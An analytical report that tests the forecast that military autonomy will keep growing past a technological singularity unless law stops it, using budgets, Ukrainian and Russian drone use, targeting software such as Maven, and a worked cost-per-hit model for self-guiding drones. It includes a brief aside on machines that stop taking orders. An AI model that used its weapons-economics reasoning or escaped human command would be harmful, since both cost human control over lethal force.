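# Will military autonomy keep growing past a technological singularity unless law stops it?

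## Stating the claim so that it can be judged

Military autonomy is the share of military functions, such as navigating, choosing and attacking targets, and planning operations, that machines perform without a person deciding each time. Naval mines have exploded without a human order for centuries, and since the 1970s warships have carried guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves, because a sailor would react too late. Artificial intelligence (AI) has widened the range of functions that machines can take over. This has led to the forecast that armed forces will keep handing decisions to machines, up to and past the moment when AI surpasses the people who build it, unless law stops them.

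The forecast has no single author, but parts of it appear in many places. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published in 2026 by the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that military decision-making may exceed the limits of human cognition if states agree on no common rules. An unsigned, undated article on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, comes closer to the forecast's full wording, predicting that "the march of automation will continue" unless China, Russia and the United States agree on limits.

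Nobody could judge whether the forecast as worded is right or wrong, because "autonomy" covers many functions that can grow at different speeds, and people use "singularity" for two different events.

### Autonomy, one function at a time

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study for diplomats, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. The institute considers it "imprecise, if not meaningless" to call a whole system autonomous, since the nature of the task matters more than the system's overall level of autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, make the same point by comparing a toaster with a mine. Both work by simple switches and run without a human once somebody has set them, but people worry only about the mine.

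Scharre and Horowitz also distinguish between how complex a machine is, which function it performs and what part a person keeps, which the word "autonomy" tends to blur. Each can vary independently. A very capable image-recognition system may only advise an officer, while a tripwire kills with no intelligence at all. So better AI does not by itself mean more autonomy, because someone still has to hand the function over to the machine.

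Military writers describe the person's part with the image of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the machine stops and waits for approval, "on the loop" if the machine acts alone while a person watches and can intervene, and "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. Suppose an artillery unit sends out a drone to find and destroy enemy guns:

| Step in the mission | In the loop: a person approves each attack | On the loop: a person supervises with a veto | Out of the loop: no person can intervene |
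| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the search area and type of target | Person | Person | Person |
| Flying there | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Spotting and identifying a gun | Machine, and a person checks | Machine, and a person watches | Machine |
| Deciding to strike | Person | Machine, unless a person cancels in time | Machine |
| Homing in and detonating | Machine | Machine | Machine |

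Most of the mission looks the same in every column. The differences are in identifying the gun and deciding to strike, which are the steps that the legal and moral argument is about. This report, like the US Defense Department, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The drones in the second and third columns both qualify, because the supervisor in the second can veto a strike but doesn't have to act for it to go ahead. A drone can also move between columns in flight. If the enemy jams a supervised drone's radio link and its software lets it carry on, it becomes unsupervised without anyone having decided that it should.

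The first column can miss a loss of human control, because an army could keep a person in the loop for every strike and report no growth in autonomous attacks while losing most of that control. Human control means a person's real ability to understand, decide on and stop a use of force, which an approval button does not guarantee. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argue that operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the attack is lawful. An operator with five seconds and a blurred image would not know enough to meet these conditions. Horowitz and Scharre also require that the weapon be designed and tested for effective control, and that operators be trained to use it.

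A single measure of autonomy hides these differences. If an army fits automatic navigation to ten thousand drones but still has people approve every strike, its autonomy has risen sharply in navigation but not in the decision to strike, which is what most people care about. SIPRI notes that in 2012 the US Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, gave up on defining "levels" of autonomy because it considered the effort a waste of time and money. Readers can spot the mistake of treating autonomy as one quantity in any sentence that describes weapons as becoming "more autonomous" without naming a function.

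The choice of definition can also shift the date when military autonomy began by decades. The British defence ministry's 2017 definition required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent", which a gun that reacts to radar tracks does not. The International Committee of the Red Cross required only that a weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention, as the shipboard guns of the 1970s can. Switching between these definitions partway through an argument can create the appearance of growth or hide it.

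### The technological singularity

The idea of a singularity in history began as a remark in conversation. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled talking with the mathematician about how accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's account of the remark does not mention thinking machines.

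The statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaled up at growing expense to that of a baby and then, for little more, to that of a baby Newton. People would educate it, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

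In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the runaway growth in machine intelligence that Good had described. Vinge, a science fiction writer, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that period has not ended. He also saw the singularity as a limit on prediction, a point where "our old models must be discarded". He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate carefully felt "an opaque wall across the future".

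Under Vinge's version of the singularity, nobody could know whether armies will keep delegating afterwards, so the forecast needs a milder version. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes a loose sense of the word (fast change with unpredictable results), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity) and a core sense (Good's loop of machines designing better machines, with or without the infinities). The working definition here stays close to the core sense: a technological singularity is the point at which AI surpasses people at improving AI, so that progress speeds up beyond what people can follow or predict. The details of a post-singularity army may then be impossible to predict, but a broad claim, such as "people will make fewer of the decisions", can still be true or false.

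Good's argument still depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which may not hold: that each gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Suppose instead that a 10 percent gain makes possible only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The compounded total levels off about 21 percent above the start, so there is no intelligence explosion. Chalmers also warns that a self-improving skill such as programming raises other abilities, such as the capacity to create weapons, only to the extent that they correlate with it. An AI could become superhuman at writing AI software well before anyone had a better way to tell a soldier from a farmer through smoke.

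### The battlefield singularity

The other singularity is about the pace of combat. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, surveyed Chinese-language military writing for a Washington think tank and found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected a point at which the human mind could no longer keep up with the speed of decisions in war. They expected commanders to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping final authority without taking part in each decision. A Stanley Center paper on China (2020) describes something similar, "flash wars" in which hypersonic weapons and massed drones leave autonomous systems to fight one another because only they would be fast enough.

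This argument requires only that AI react faster than a person, not that it be superhuman in other ways. Kania uses "AI" to mean narrow AI, software for particular tasks such as recognising images. Missile defence already involves attacks that arrive too quickly for a human to respond, and by 2015, according to Scharre and Horowitz, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with human-supervised autonomous modes for such attacks. It is unclear how far the same pressure extends beyond missile defence. Kania found no sign of a consensus within the PLA and thought an early move to full autonomy unlikely, partly because PLA leaders prefer to centralise authority. The survey is good evidence of what some Chinese officers expected in 2017, but weak evidence of what China would go on to field.

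Journalism often confuses the two singularities. Quartz's *Should We Fear the Rise of Killer Robots* explains Vinge's idea and then presents it as a summary of the fear that robotic weapons inspire. This confusion can lead believers to mistake drones that react in milliseconds for proof that runaway AI is near, and sceptics to wrongly dismiss autonomous weapons because they consider superintelligence science fiction. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that autonomous weapons require fewer assumptions about the course of technology than superintelligence does.

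The military stakes differ too. Shulman and Armstrong, writing about arms races towards an intelligence explosion, judged that combat robots do not greatly upset the balance between leading powers, because a state that lags slightly can fall back on older weapons, including nuclear ones. They saw the danger in AI that speeds up research, because a state with a lead of a few months could then be many generations ahead in weaponry. A rule that a person must approve each attack would affect the battlefield singularity but not that kind of race.

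### Four propositions in one forecast

Once the terms are fixed, the forecast comes apart into four propositions:

1. AI's present faults will not stop military autonomy from growing.
2. The growth will outlast a technological singularity.
3. Nothing but law would stop it.
4. Law could stop it.

Strictly, the word "unless" commits a forecaster only to the first three. "The match will go ahead unless it snows" can be true even if the match would also go ahead in snow. A legislator deciding whether a treaty is worth the effort needs the fourth as well. A person can accept the first three and reject the fourth, as Vinge did when he argued that forbidding such advances only lets someone else get them first.

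The claim about faults would be weaker if armed forces withdrew or refused to buy autonomous systems because the systems misidentified targets or failed under jamming, and were still holding back years later with no rule requiring it. One cancelled programme would not be enough, because armies often cancel a programme and then buy the next model.

Nobody can yet observe what happens after a technological singularity, so the evidence on whether growth would outlast one has to be indirect. The claim would be weaker if militaries delegate for reasons that a singularity would remove. Rivalry is the clearest example. Shulman and Armstrong describe a leading power that gets far enough ahead to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely, which would end the race that drove it to delegate. The claim would also be weaker if commanders took functions back as their systems became harder to predict. Its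 wording needs repair before anyone judges it, because the delegated share cannot exceed 100 percent and "keeps growing" must at some stage mean "stays high". The claim also runs into difficulty if the machines stop taking orders, since an army that has lost command of its machines has not delegated anything to them. Good made his forecast on the condition that the machine be docile, and Vinge doubted that it would be anybody's tool.

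"Nothing but law would stop it" is the easiest of the four claims to refute, because one solid counterexample is enough. The counterexample would be a force that could field a system, had a rival and a use for it, and chose for years not to field it, even though no legal limit applied. A legal limit is a binding rule, in a treaty or in national law, that forbids or restricts a weapon, a use or a line of development. A defence ministry's own policy does not qualify if the ministry can rewrite it at will, and neither does a non-binding political declaration. If either of these were enough to stop a force from fielding a system, the claim would be false. The reluctance to delegate that Kania noticed among Chinese leaders is one place to look for such a case, though a reported tendency is far from a decision to forgo a weapon.

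The power of law is harder to test, because it requires comparing what states did with what they would have done without the law. If states accept a ban and keep building the weapon, that is evidence against the law's power. If a ban holds on a weapon nobody wanted, that is little evidence either way. The comparison matters most for a pre-emptive ban, which states agree before a weapon is in wide use, because there is hardly any record of what they would otherwise have done with it. Verification, or checking whether the other parties are keeping an agreement, is a particular worry with AI because it is dual-use, meaning that the same software can have civilian and military uses. The main forum for talks on these weapons has been the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus, so a failure to agree there shows that some states did not want a rule, not that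 a rule would have failed.

### Where law belongs among the things that could stop it

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of reasons why an intelligence explosion might not happen. Some are obstacles to building advanced AI at all: intelligence may have a ceiling not far above the human level, returns may diminish as in the 21 percent example, or the skill that improves itself may not bring other skills with it. The others, which Chalmers calls defeaters, leave the capacity intact but unused. Defeaters can be situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of resources, or motivational, in which people or the machines themselves are disinclined to go on or somebody actively prevents it. The motivational group includes prevention by legal means, as well as by money and by force.

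Claims about weapons can be sorted the same way. The claim about AI's faults is mostly about capacity, meaning whether machines can do the job, while the two claims about law are about choice. Since law is one motive among several, "nothing but law" already looks like a strong claim. Anyone who makes it must show that disinclination, cost and fear of losing command would all fail to stop military autonomy from growing. Law also depends on the other motives, because governments have to want a treaty enough to sign it and then obey it.

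Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, but doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. A discussion at West Point, the US Army's academy, gave his doubt some support. Cadets and staff there agreed that their government would not block advanced AI, because it would fear that a foreign power would get it first. This was a single conversation among people in one army, but it illustrates the counterargument.

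Because choice is involved, claims about what armed forces will do are easily confused with claims about what they should do. *The Case for Killer Robots* (Marks, 2020) argues that the American military "needs to continue" developing lethal AI. This is advice, which would be pointless if the military could not stop. It is a mistake to read the book as evidence that development will continue, or a campaign for a ban as evidence that it will end. The confusion shows when "must" or "needs to" appears where the argument requires "will".

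Finally, the forecast needs a closing date. Without one, no result can count against it, because a defender can call any stall in growth a pause before the singularity. Proposed dates for the singularity vary widely: Good expected it in the twentieth century, which ended without it, Vinge's window closes in 2030, and Chalmers preferred to speak of "within centuries". A testable version would be that between December 2026 and December 2031, unless a binding rule restricts them, the armed forces of the United States, China and Russia will carry out a rising share of their attacks without a person approving each one. For the part about the singularity, the judge would also name a sign in advance, such as AI systems producing most of the improvements in their successors without human researchers. If that sign has not appeared by December 2031, this part of the forecast stays unjudged, even if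 military autonomy has grown.

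## Measuring how fast military autonomy is growing

No armed force publishes the share of its attacks that nobody approves, so a forecast of that share has no starting figure. Anyone judging the forecast has to use four substitutes: the money governments budget, the machines they field, the functions they hand over, and the time a person still spends on each decision. All four moved in the forecast's direction in 2025 and 2026, but at very different speeds. The US budget request for autonomy quadrupled in a year and drones that steer themselves onto a target became common in Ukraine, but people still made most of the decisions to strike.

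### What machines already did decades ago

Some military autonomy that looks recent is decades old. Shipboard guns that can fire themselves, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, date from the 1970s. Aegis, the radar and missile system that American cruisers have carried since 1983, lets the crew choose how much to automate. In its most automatic mode, it launches interceptors at anything that meets criteria the crew entered beforehand, unless someone stops it.

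Automation of one narrow task, stopping a missile in its last seconds, reached its limit more than forty years ago. Since then, it could grow only by spreading to more ships and countries, or to other kinds of target. Armies later fitted similar systems to tanks. Al Qubaisi (2025) surveyed the field in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* and found that defensive systems were still the most common autonomous weapons. Some attack weapons are autonomous too. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area, finds an enemy radar by its signal and dives on it, with no person involved after launch.

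Al Qubaisi also describes the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun that can fire without human input but reportedly needs a person's authorisation where the army has deployed it. The forecast is about how soldiers use weapons, and by that measure the gun would not count as autonomous, although it would in a count of what weapons can do.

Simple electronics could handle missiles and active radars because both stand out from their surroundings, but a lorry on a country road is harder to distinguish. The main novelty of the 2020s is software that picks targets like the lorry out of a camera image, on drones cheap enough to throw away.

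### Money

The Pentagon first gave autonomy its own section in its budget request for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The $13.4 billion it requested mostly measures how much it wanted to spend on machines without a crew aboard. According to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*, $9.4 billion (70 percent) was for "unmanned and remotely-operated" aircraft, and only $1.2 billion (9 percent) was for autonomy software and related technology. The aircraft figure includes drones flown by a pilot on the ground. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) reports an analysis that located the money by searching budget documents for three terms, including "remotely operated".

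DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reported that the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, four times its earlier request. The category had since changed to include "contested logistics", meaning supply under enemy attack. The $75 billion total in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) also includes defences against drones.

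Under the request, funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests and integrates uncrewed systems, would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion, an increase of more than 24,000 percent. Much of the increase comes from moving money between budget headings. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request combines purchases, training and upkeep for all uncrewed systems, and that the office would have up to five years to spend the money, or could spend it in two if it needed to move quickly. Spread evenly, that is about $11 billion to $27 billion a year, which could be anything from slightly less than the $13.4 billion sought for 2026 to double that amount.

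Congress also has to approve the money. The Pentagon placed $350 billion of its request in a separate bill that would go through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, found that nearly all the money for Drone Dominance, a programme to buy small drones, depended on that bill. In August, McDougall (2026) wrote in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* that DAWG's $54.6 billion would be among the biggest losses if the bill failed. After the Democrats' election victory in November, McDougall (2026) wrote in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* that the bill was unlikely to go ahead. President Trump called for it again a week later, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, described the full request as unlikely to succeed.

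The ordinary spending bills offer far less. The House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG $1 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion. Depending on whose figure one uses, the office's money is growing 240-fold, 13-fold or fourfold. Even money that Congress has approved may sit unused. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee complains that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation package, the department had committed only half of the package's defence funds.

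The Pentagon's interest may still be strong. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that if the extra money did not come through, the department would consider giving up expensive traditional weapons for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Budgets can also miss growth in autonomy altogether, because an army that already owns drones can hand a function over to them with a software update that costs too little to show in any total.

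### Machines in the field

Counting machines avoids the problem of unspent money, provided that the machines have reached a military unit. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a former defence official said it had fielded only hundreds by the deadline. A chart of deployments that used the announced figure would have overstated the result several times over. The same mistake is likely wherever a source gives a number with the words "will field", "has selected" or "successfully tested".

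Ukraine has deployed many machines. The Australian Army Research Centre puts the country's output at about 5,000 drones a year in 2022 and 4.5 million in 2025, a 900-fold increase (the centre prints it as "900 per cent"). The later figure covers first-person-view (FPV) drones, small craft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Ukraine's government gave a figure of 3 million for the same year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. The gap of 1.5 million may exist because one figure counts drones built and the other counts drones delivered to the army. It is large enough to change any growth rate calculated from these numbers.

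An ordinary FPV drone is a remote-controlled weapon. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September 2026 that drones account for over 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), and Ukraine's Ministry of Defense counted nearly 820,000 targets hit by drones in 2025. These figures do not measure autonomy, because they would be just as high if a pilot had flown every drone by hand. Fibre-optic drones, one of the faster-growing types, even strengthen the pilot's control, because they trail a thin cable that enemy jamming cannot disrupt and the operator can steer them all the way to the target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* reported that the army received almost as many of them in under four months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

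The number of drones with automatic terminal guidance is the more telling measure. These drones steer themselves over the last stretch to the target, which Litnarovych describes as the final several hundred metres. Since at least mid-2023, Russia and Ukraine have both been working on drones that can lock onto an image of a target, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates large-scale use to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and to 2026 for the fixed-wing drones that hit supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

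The best single figure is for the Hornet, one of those fixed-wing types. A defence source told Janes (2026), a military intelligence publisher, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to September 2026, and that most of the strikes relied on AI for guidance and targeting. At that rate Ukraine would use about 40,000 a year. That is a lot for a weapon that began hitting convoys in large numbers only that spring, but it equals little more than 1 percent of the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine reported for 2025. The Hornet figure comes from one unnamed source on the side that uses the weapon.

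Russia has said less and less about its military AI since 2022, and there is no Russian figure comparable to the Hornet's. But Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that have an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. This doesn't show how often Russian units use them that way, though.

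### Functions handed over

Tracking which functions machines perform comes closest to the definition of military autonomy, but the evidence comes from interviews and official descriptions rather than statistics. In June, Ukraine's defence ministry told Euromaidan Press (2026) that its long-range drones can navigate without satellite signals by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored images. Near the target, software takes over from manual guidance, looks for military equipment in the video and corrects the final approach.

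More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts gave a similar account in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. They said navigation, recognition and final guidance were each in use on the battlefield, but they knew of no weapon that reliably combined these with choosing a target. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said Russian operators still had to choose the target before the drone could pursue it. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard went further, saying both sides already had the full capability but did not use it widely. He expected its use to increase within eighteen months. The KSE Institute (2026), attached to a Kyiv university, found in March that military AI in Ukraine was still mainly human-in-the-loop.

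There are reports of exceptions. A UN panel wrote in 2021 that drones used in Libya in 2020 could attack without a data link to an operator, though it did not establish that they had killed anyone that way. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry said that ten drones with no human oversight had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody has proved this. If both reports are accurate, the automated share of attacks on people is above zero, but the reports do not show that it is rising.

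The word "autonomous" is a poor guide to how fast military autonomy is growing, because the people who use it most often have something to sell or a budget to defend. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (Marks, 2026), the director of DAWG told senators that Russia had built its Rubicon drone unit "to field autonomous capability at scale and speed". The statement then describes trained operators using drones to hunt artillery and supply hubs, but it names no function that the drones perform alone.

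### Human time per decision

Counting functions misses that a person can still approve every decision while doing far less of the work behind it than before. Armies now use AI to sift through images, intercepted messages and other data and to suggest what to attack. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), some of this software also assigns tasks to drones and proposes the sequence of steps for a strike.

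Aviv Kochavi, who headed Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where the army had previously found about 50 a year. That is roughly a 700-fold increase. In the United States, a 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 20 people in an army corps using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, could match the output of a targeting staff of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the output was the same, human work per target fell by 99 percent. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also reports that AI replaces 99 percent of the labour in some kinds of intelligence analysis in Ukraine, but notes that these systems typically do not find, select and attack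 targets on their own.

Human review of a target chosen by software can be very short. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender marked as a target, mainly to check that the person was a man. Israel's military replied that its software only assists analysts, who must examine each target independently.

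These comparisons have weaknesses. Listing 100 targets a day does not mean attacking all of them, and the American figure comes from comparing a staff tested in an exercise with one that was fighting a war. A quick decision can still be careful, since an officer may have spent hours beforehand studying the area and setting the rules.

### China

China is the hardest of the three leading powers to measure by any of these methods. Its government publishes total defence spending but not the amount spent on autonomy, and its forces have not fought a war with these systems, so there are no strikes to count. The army displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The display is evidence that the designs exist, but it is little evidence of how many are in service or what they do without a person involved.

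Outsiders' descriptions of Chinese systems are often based on advertising. In 2019 the US defence secretary said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy, including lethal strikes. This was a rival government's account of manufacturers' claims, and it did not concern China's own forces. The sensible entry for China in December 2026 is "unknown". Analysts who treat the parade as evidence of deployment will overstate the pace, and others will probably understate it if they assume that China is showing restraint because no autonomous attacks have been reported.

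### Scoring one strike

Suppose an army wants to destroy a supply lorry from the air. In 2015 it might have used an American Reaper, a large drone that flies on autopilot and fires a missile that homes in on a laser spot. In 2022 a Ukrainian unit might have used an early FPV drone, flown by hand all the way. By 2026 it could use a fixed-wing drone with the functions that Ukraine's ministry describes, with a person still approving the attack. The times below are round numbers for an imagined one-hour mission. The consequence weights add up to 100 and reflect one possible judgement of how much each step matters.

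| Step | 2015 | 2022 | 2026 | Time | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the area and type of target | Person | Person | Person | 10 min | 20 |
| Fly to the area | Machine | Person | Machine | 30 min | 5 |
| Search for vehicles | Person | Person | Machine | 15 min | 10 |
| Identify one as military | Person | Person | Machine | 30 sec | 20 |
| Decide to attack | Person | Person | Person | 10 sec | 35 |
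| Steer to impact | Machine | Person | Machine | 20 sec | 5 |
| Assess the damage | Person | Person | Person | 4 min | 5 |
| **Share automated, steps equal** | 29% | 0% | 57% | | |
| **Share automated, by time** | 51% | 0% | 76% | | |
| **Share automated, by consequence** | 10% | 0% | 40% | | |

The share falls to zero in 2022 because the cheap drones of that year were less automated than the expensive ones that came before them. Measured growth therefore depends on the starting year. The share rises from zero to 57 percent if the series starts in 2022, but only doubles if it starts in 2015. The 2015 score also depends on a judgement about whether steering the missile was a human step, since the Reaper's crew had to keep the laser on the lorry while the missile flew. If it was, the equal-weight share for 2015 drops from 29 to 14 percent.

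The choice of weights matters even more for the next change armies might make. If the 2026 drone also made the decision to attack, the share would rise from 57 to 71 percent with all steps weighted equally, from 76 to 77 percent with steps weighted by time, and from 40 to 75 percent with steps weighted by consequence. Because the decision takes ten seconds, a measure based on time would barely reflect the change that the forecast is about. A measure based on consequence depends heavily on who sets the weights, and a defence ministry and a campaign group would set them differently.

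Officials already publish scores of this kind without giving the weights. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reported that in 2026 Ukraine announced an interceptor drone had shot down a Russian attack drone with 95 percent of the process automated, from launch to destruction. The operator clicked once. If that click was the order to attack, the operator's share of the process was more than a third by the weights in the table, but almost zero when measured by time.

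## Checking whether AI's present faults slow adoption

Machines that find or choose targets make mistakes, some of them lethal, but most armies have not waited for the machines to improve. An army compares a faulty machine with the alternatives available that day, which may be a pilot who has lost the signal or a crew with less than a minute to react.

### Why armies accept machines that make mistakes

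In Ukraine the most direct pressure toward autonomy is jamming, which blocks an FPV drone's video signal with radio noise. Reception is worst over the last few hundred metres, because jammers are often near the things they protect and the drone drops low, where trees and buildings also block the signal. Automatic terminal guidance needs no signal over that stretch, so to be useful it only has to steer better than a pilot who has lost the video.

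Air defence crews need speed because missiles can arrive faster than people can react, but in the Iran war of 2026 American planners chose a fast pace themselves, and software made it easier to choose. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation. The Pentagon's Maven software cut the work of building and checking target lists from hours to minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI tools could turn work that used to take hours or even days into seconds, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

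Militaries are also short of people. A remotely flown drone needs a trained pilot for the whole flight, and the enemy hunts pilots. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to prepare targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Some Chinese military writers recommend using uncrewed weapons to watch the country's long borders with fewer soldiers. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, found this argument among about 370 articles on military theory that the Chinese army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published in 2023.

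An army can tolerate more failures from a cheaper weapon. An interceptor that costs millions has to work nearly every time, but an army can lose most of its $500 drones and still benefit from using them. Civilian industry lowers the price further, since makers of phones and cameras have already paid to develop small chips and image recognition. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven grew out of Palantir's Gotham, a data platform also sold to police forces and companies, and that Maven uses commercial language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. Some *PLA Daily* writers doubted that civilian methods would carry over so easily, because battlefield data is incomplete and partly false. Fear of falling behind a rival adds to the pressure to adopt AI.

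### What a hit costs

A cheap weapon can fail often and still be worth buying, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a remotely guided drone costs $500 and a self-guiding one costs $800. Half of all drones fail for ordinary reasons, such as dud warheads or enemy fire. With a clear signal, pilots hit the target with the other half, but under jamming they manage only 10 hits per 100 drones. The self-guiding drone needs no signal, but software errors ruin a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, leaving 40 hits per 100. Under jamming, each hit therefore costs $5,000 with remotely guided drones and $2,000 with self-guiding ones.

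| | Remotely guided, clear signal | Remotely guided, jamming | Self-guiding, with or without jamming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of 100 drones | $50,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Hits | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Cost per hit | $1,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |

Without jamming, the piloted drone costs less per hit. That would be true even if the self-guiding drone's software never made an error, because 50 hits for $80,000 would still come to $1,600 each. Under jamming, the self-guiding drone costs less than half as much per hit as the piloted one. The two types break even when the enemy jams 62.5 percent of flights.

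Under jamming, self-guiding drones cost less per hit than piloted ones unless their software spoils at least 68% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. If it spoils a share *e* of those attacks, 100 drones make 50 × (1 − *e*) hits, at $1,600 / (1 − *e*) per hit. That equals the $5,000 per hit of piloted drones when *e* is 0.68.

That result treats a mistake as a wasted drone and nothing more. Now suppose that half of the software's errors end in a strike on something else, such as a friendly vehicle or a bus. At the 20 percent error rate, 100 drones produce 40 right hits and 5 wrong ones. If the army counts each wrong hit as a loss of *C* dollars, a right hit costs ($80,000 + 5*C*) / 40, which reaches $5,000 when *C* is $24,000. More generally, self-guidance pays only while *e* stays below 170,000 / (250,000 + 25*C*):

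| Loss the army counts for each wrong hit | Highest error rate at which self-guidance pays under jamming |
| --- | --- |
| $0 | 68% |
| $10,000 | 34% |
| $24,000 | 20% |
| $100,000 | 6% |
| $1 million | 0.7% |

The answer depends mostly on how seriously an army takes its mistakes. An army that doesn't care about killing civilians can use software that a more careful one would have to reject. Fewer errors end in a strike on the wrong thing over open sea, or over a strip of front that civilians have left, so even a careful army can tolerate a higher error rate there. The calculation also overstates the pilots' accuracy by assuming that they never hit the wrong target.

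Operators can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a fibre-optic cable. A fibre-optic drone that cost $1,000 and hit its target half the time would match the self-guiding drone's $2,000 per hit. But the cable limits its range to tens of kilometres, so jamming creates the strongest pressure for self-guidance in drones that fly further.

### How the machines go wrong

The most ordinary fault is bad data. *PLA Daily* writers complained that reconnaissance data and intercepted messages arrive without the labels a computer needs to identify what they show, and that an enemy's camouflage mixes false information with true. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a Yeshiva World article relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven cannot correct outdated entries in the US military's main intelligence databases, so a site that stopped being military years ago can still appear as a military one.

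Software also does worse in conditions unlike those in its training data. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. These figures are too old to describe Maven today, but they show why a buyer should ask for accuracy in the worst conditions as well as the average. A drone that erred in more than 70 percent of its attacks would fail the cost test above, even for an army that did not care about hitting the wrong targets.

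An enemy can cause errors on purpose. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops practise what their army calls "counter-AI warfare". They change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and feed false data into an opponent's systems. They also train their own side to notice when its machines are wrong. Simpler methods also work. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

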